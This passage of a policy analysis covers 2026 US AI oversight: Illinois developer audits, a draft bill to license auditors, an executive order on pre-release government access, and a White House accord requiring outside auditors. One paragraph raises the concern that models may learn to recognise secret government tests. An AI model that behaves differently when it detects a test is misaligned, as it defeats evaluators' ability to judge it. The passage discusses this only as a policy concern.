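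OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, joined Anthropic in backing the Illinois audits, according to Particle News, while trade groups objected to the audits' effects on liability and open-source work. The audits check each developer yearly against its own framework, so supporting them is a smaller concession than accepting SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

### Federal testing and the White House Accord

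DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress have circulated a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license and oversee the auditors of large developers. The executive branch has moved faster but published much less.

An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration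 was refusing to release information about the framework.

Officials who keep the terms of their tests private can change those terms overnight, without the delays of American rulemaking. But outside researchers cannot check whether the tests have become too easy, whether models have learned to recognise them, or whether two companies face the same ones. Keeping the questions secret helps keep them out of training data, but officials do not need to hide procedural details such as who decides that a model has failed and how often the tests are replaced.

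On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, making voluntary commitments about their internal organisation. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors a month before they know what the auditors will check. Standards on who must approve a release and what records a company keeps could stay useful for years. If the standards also name particular tests, they will need to include a date for replacing those tests.
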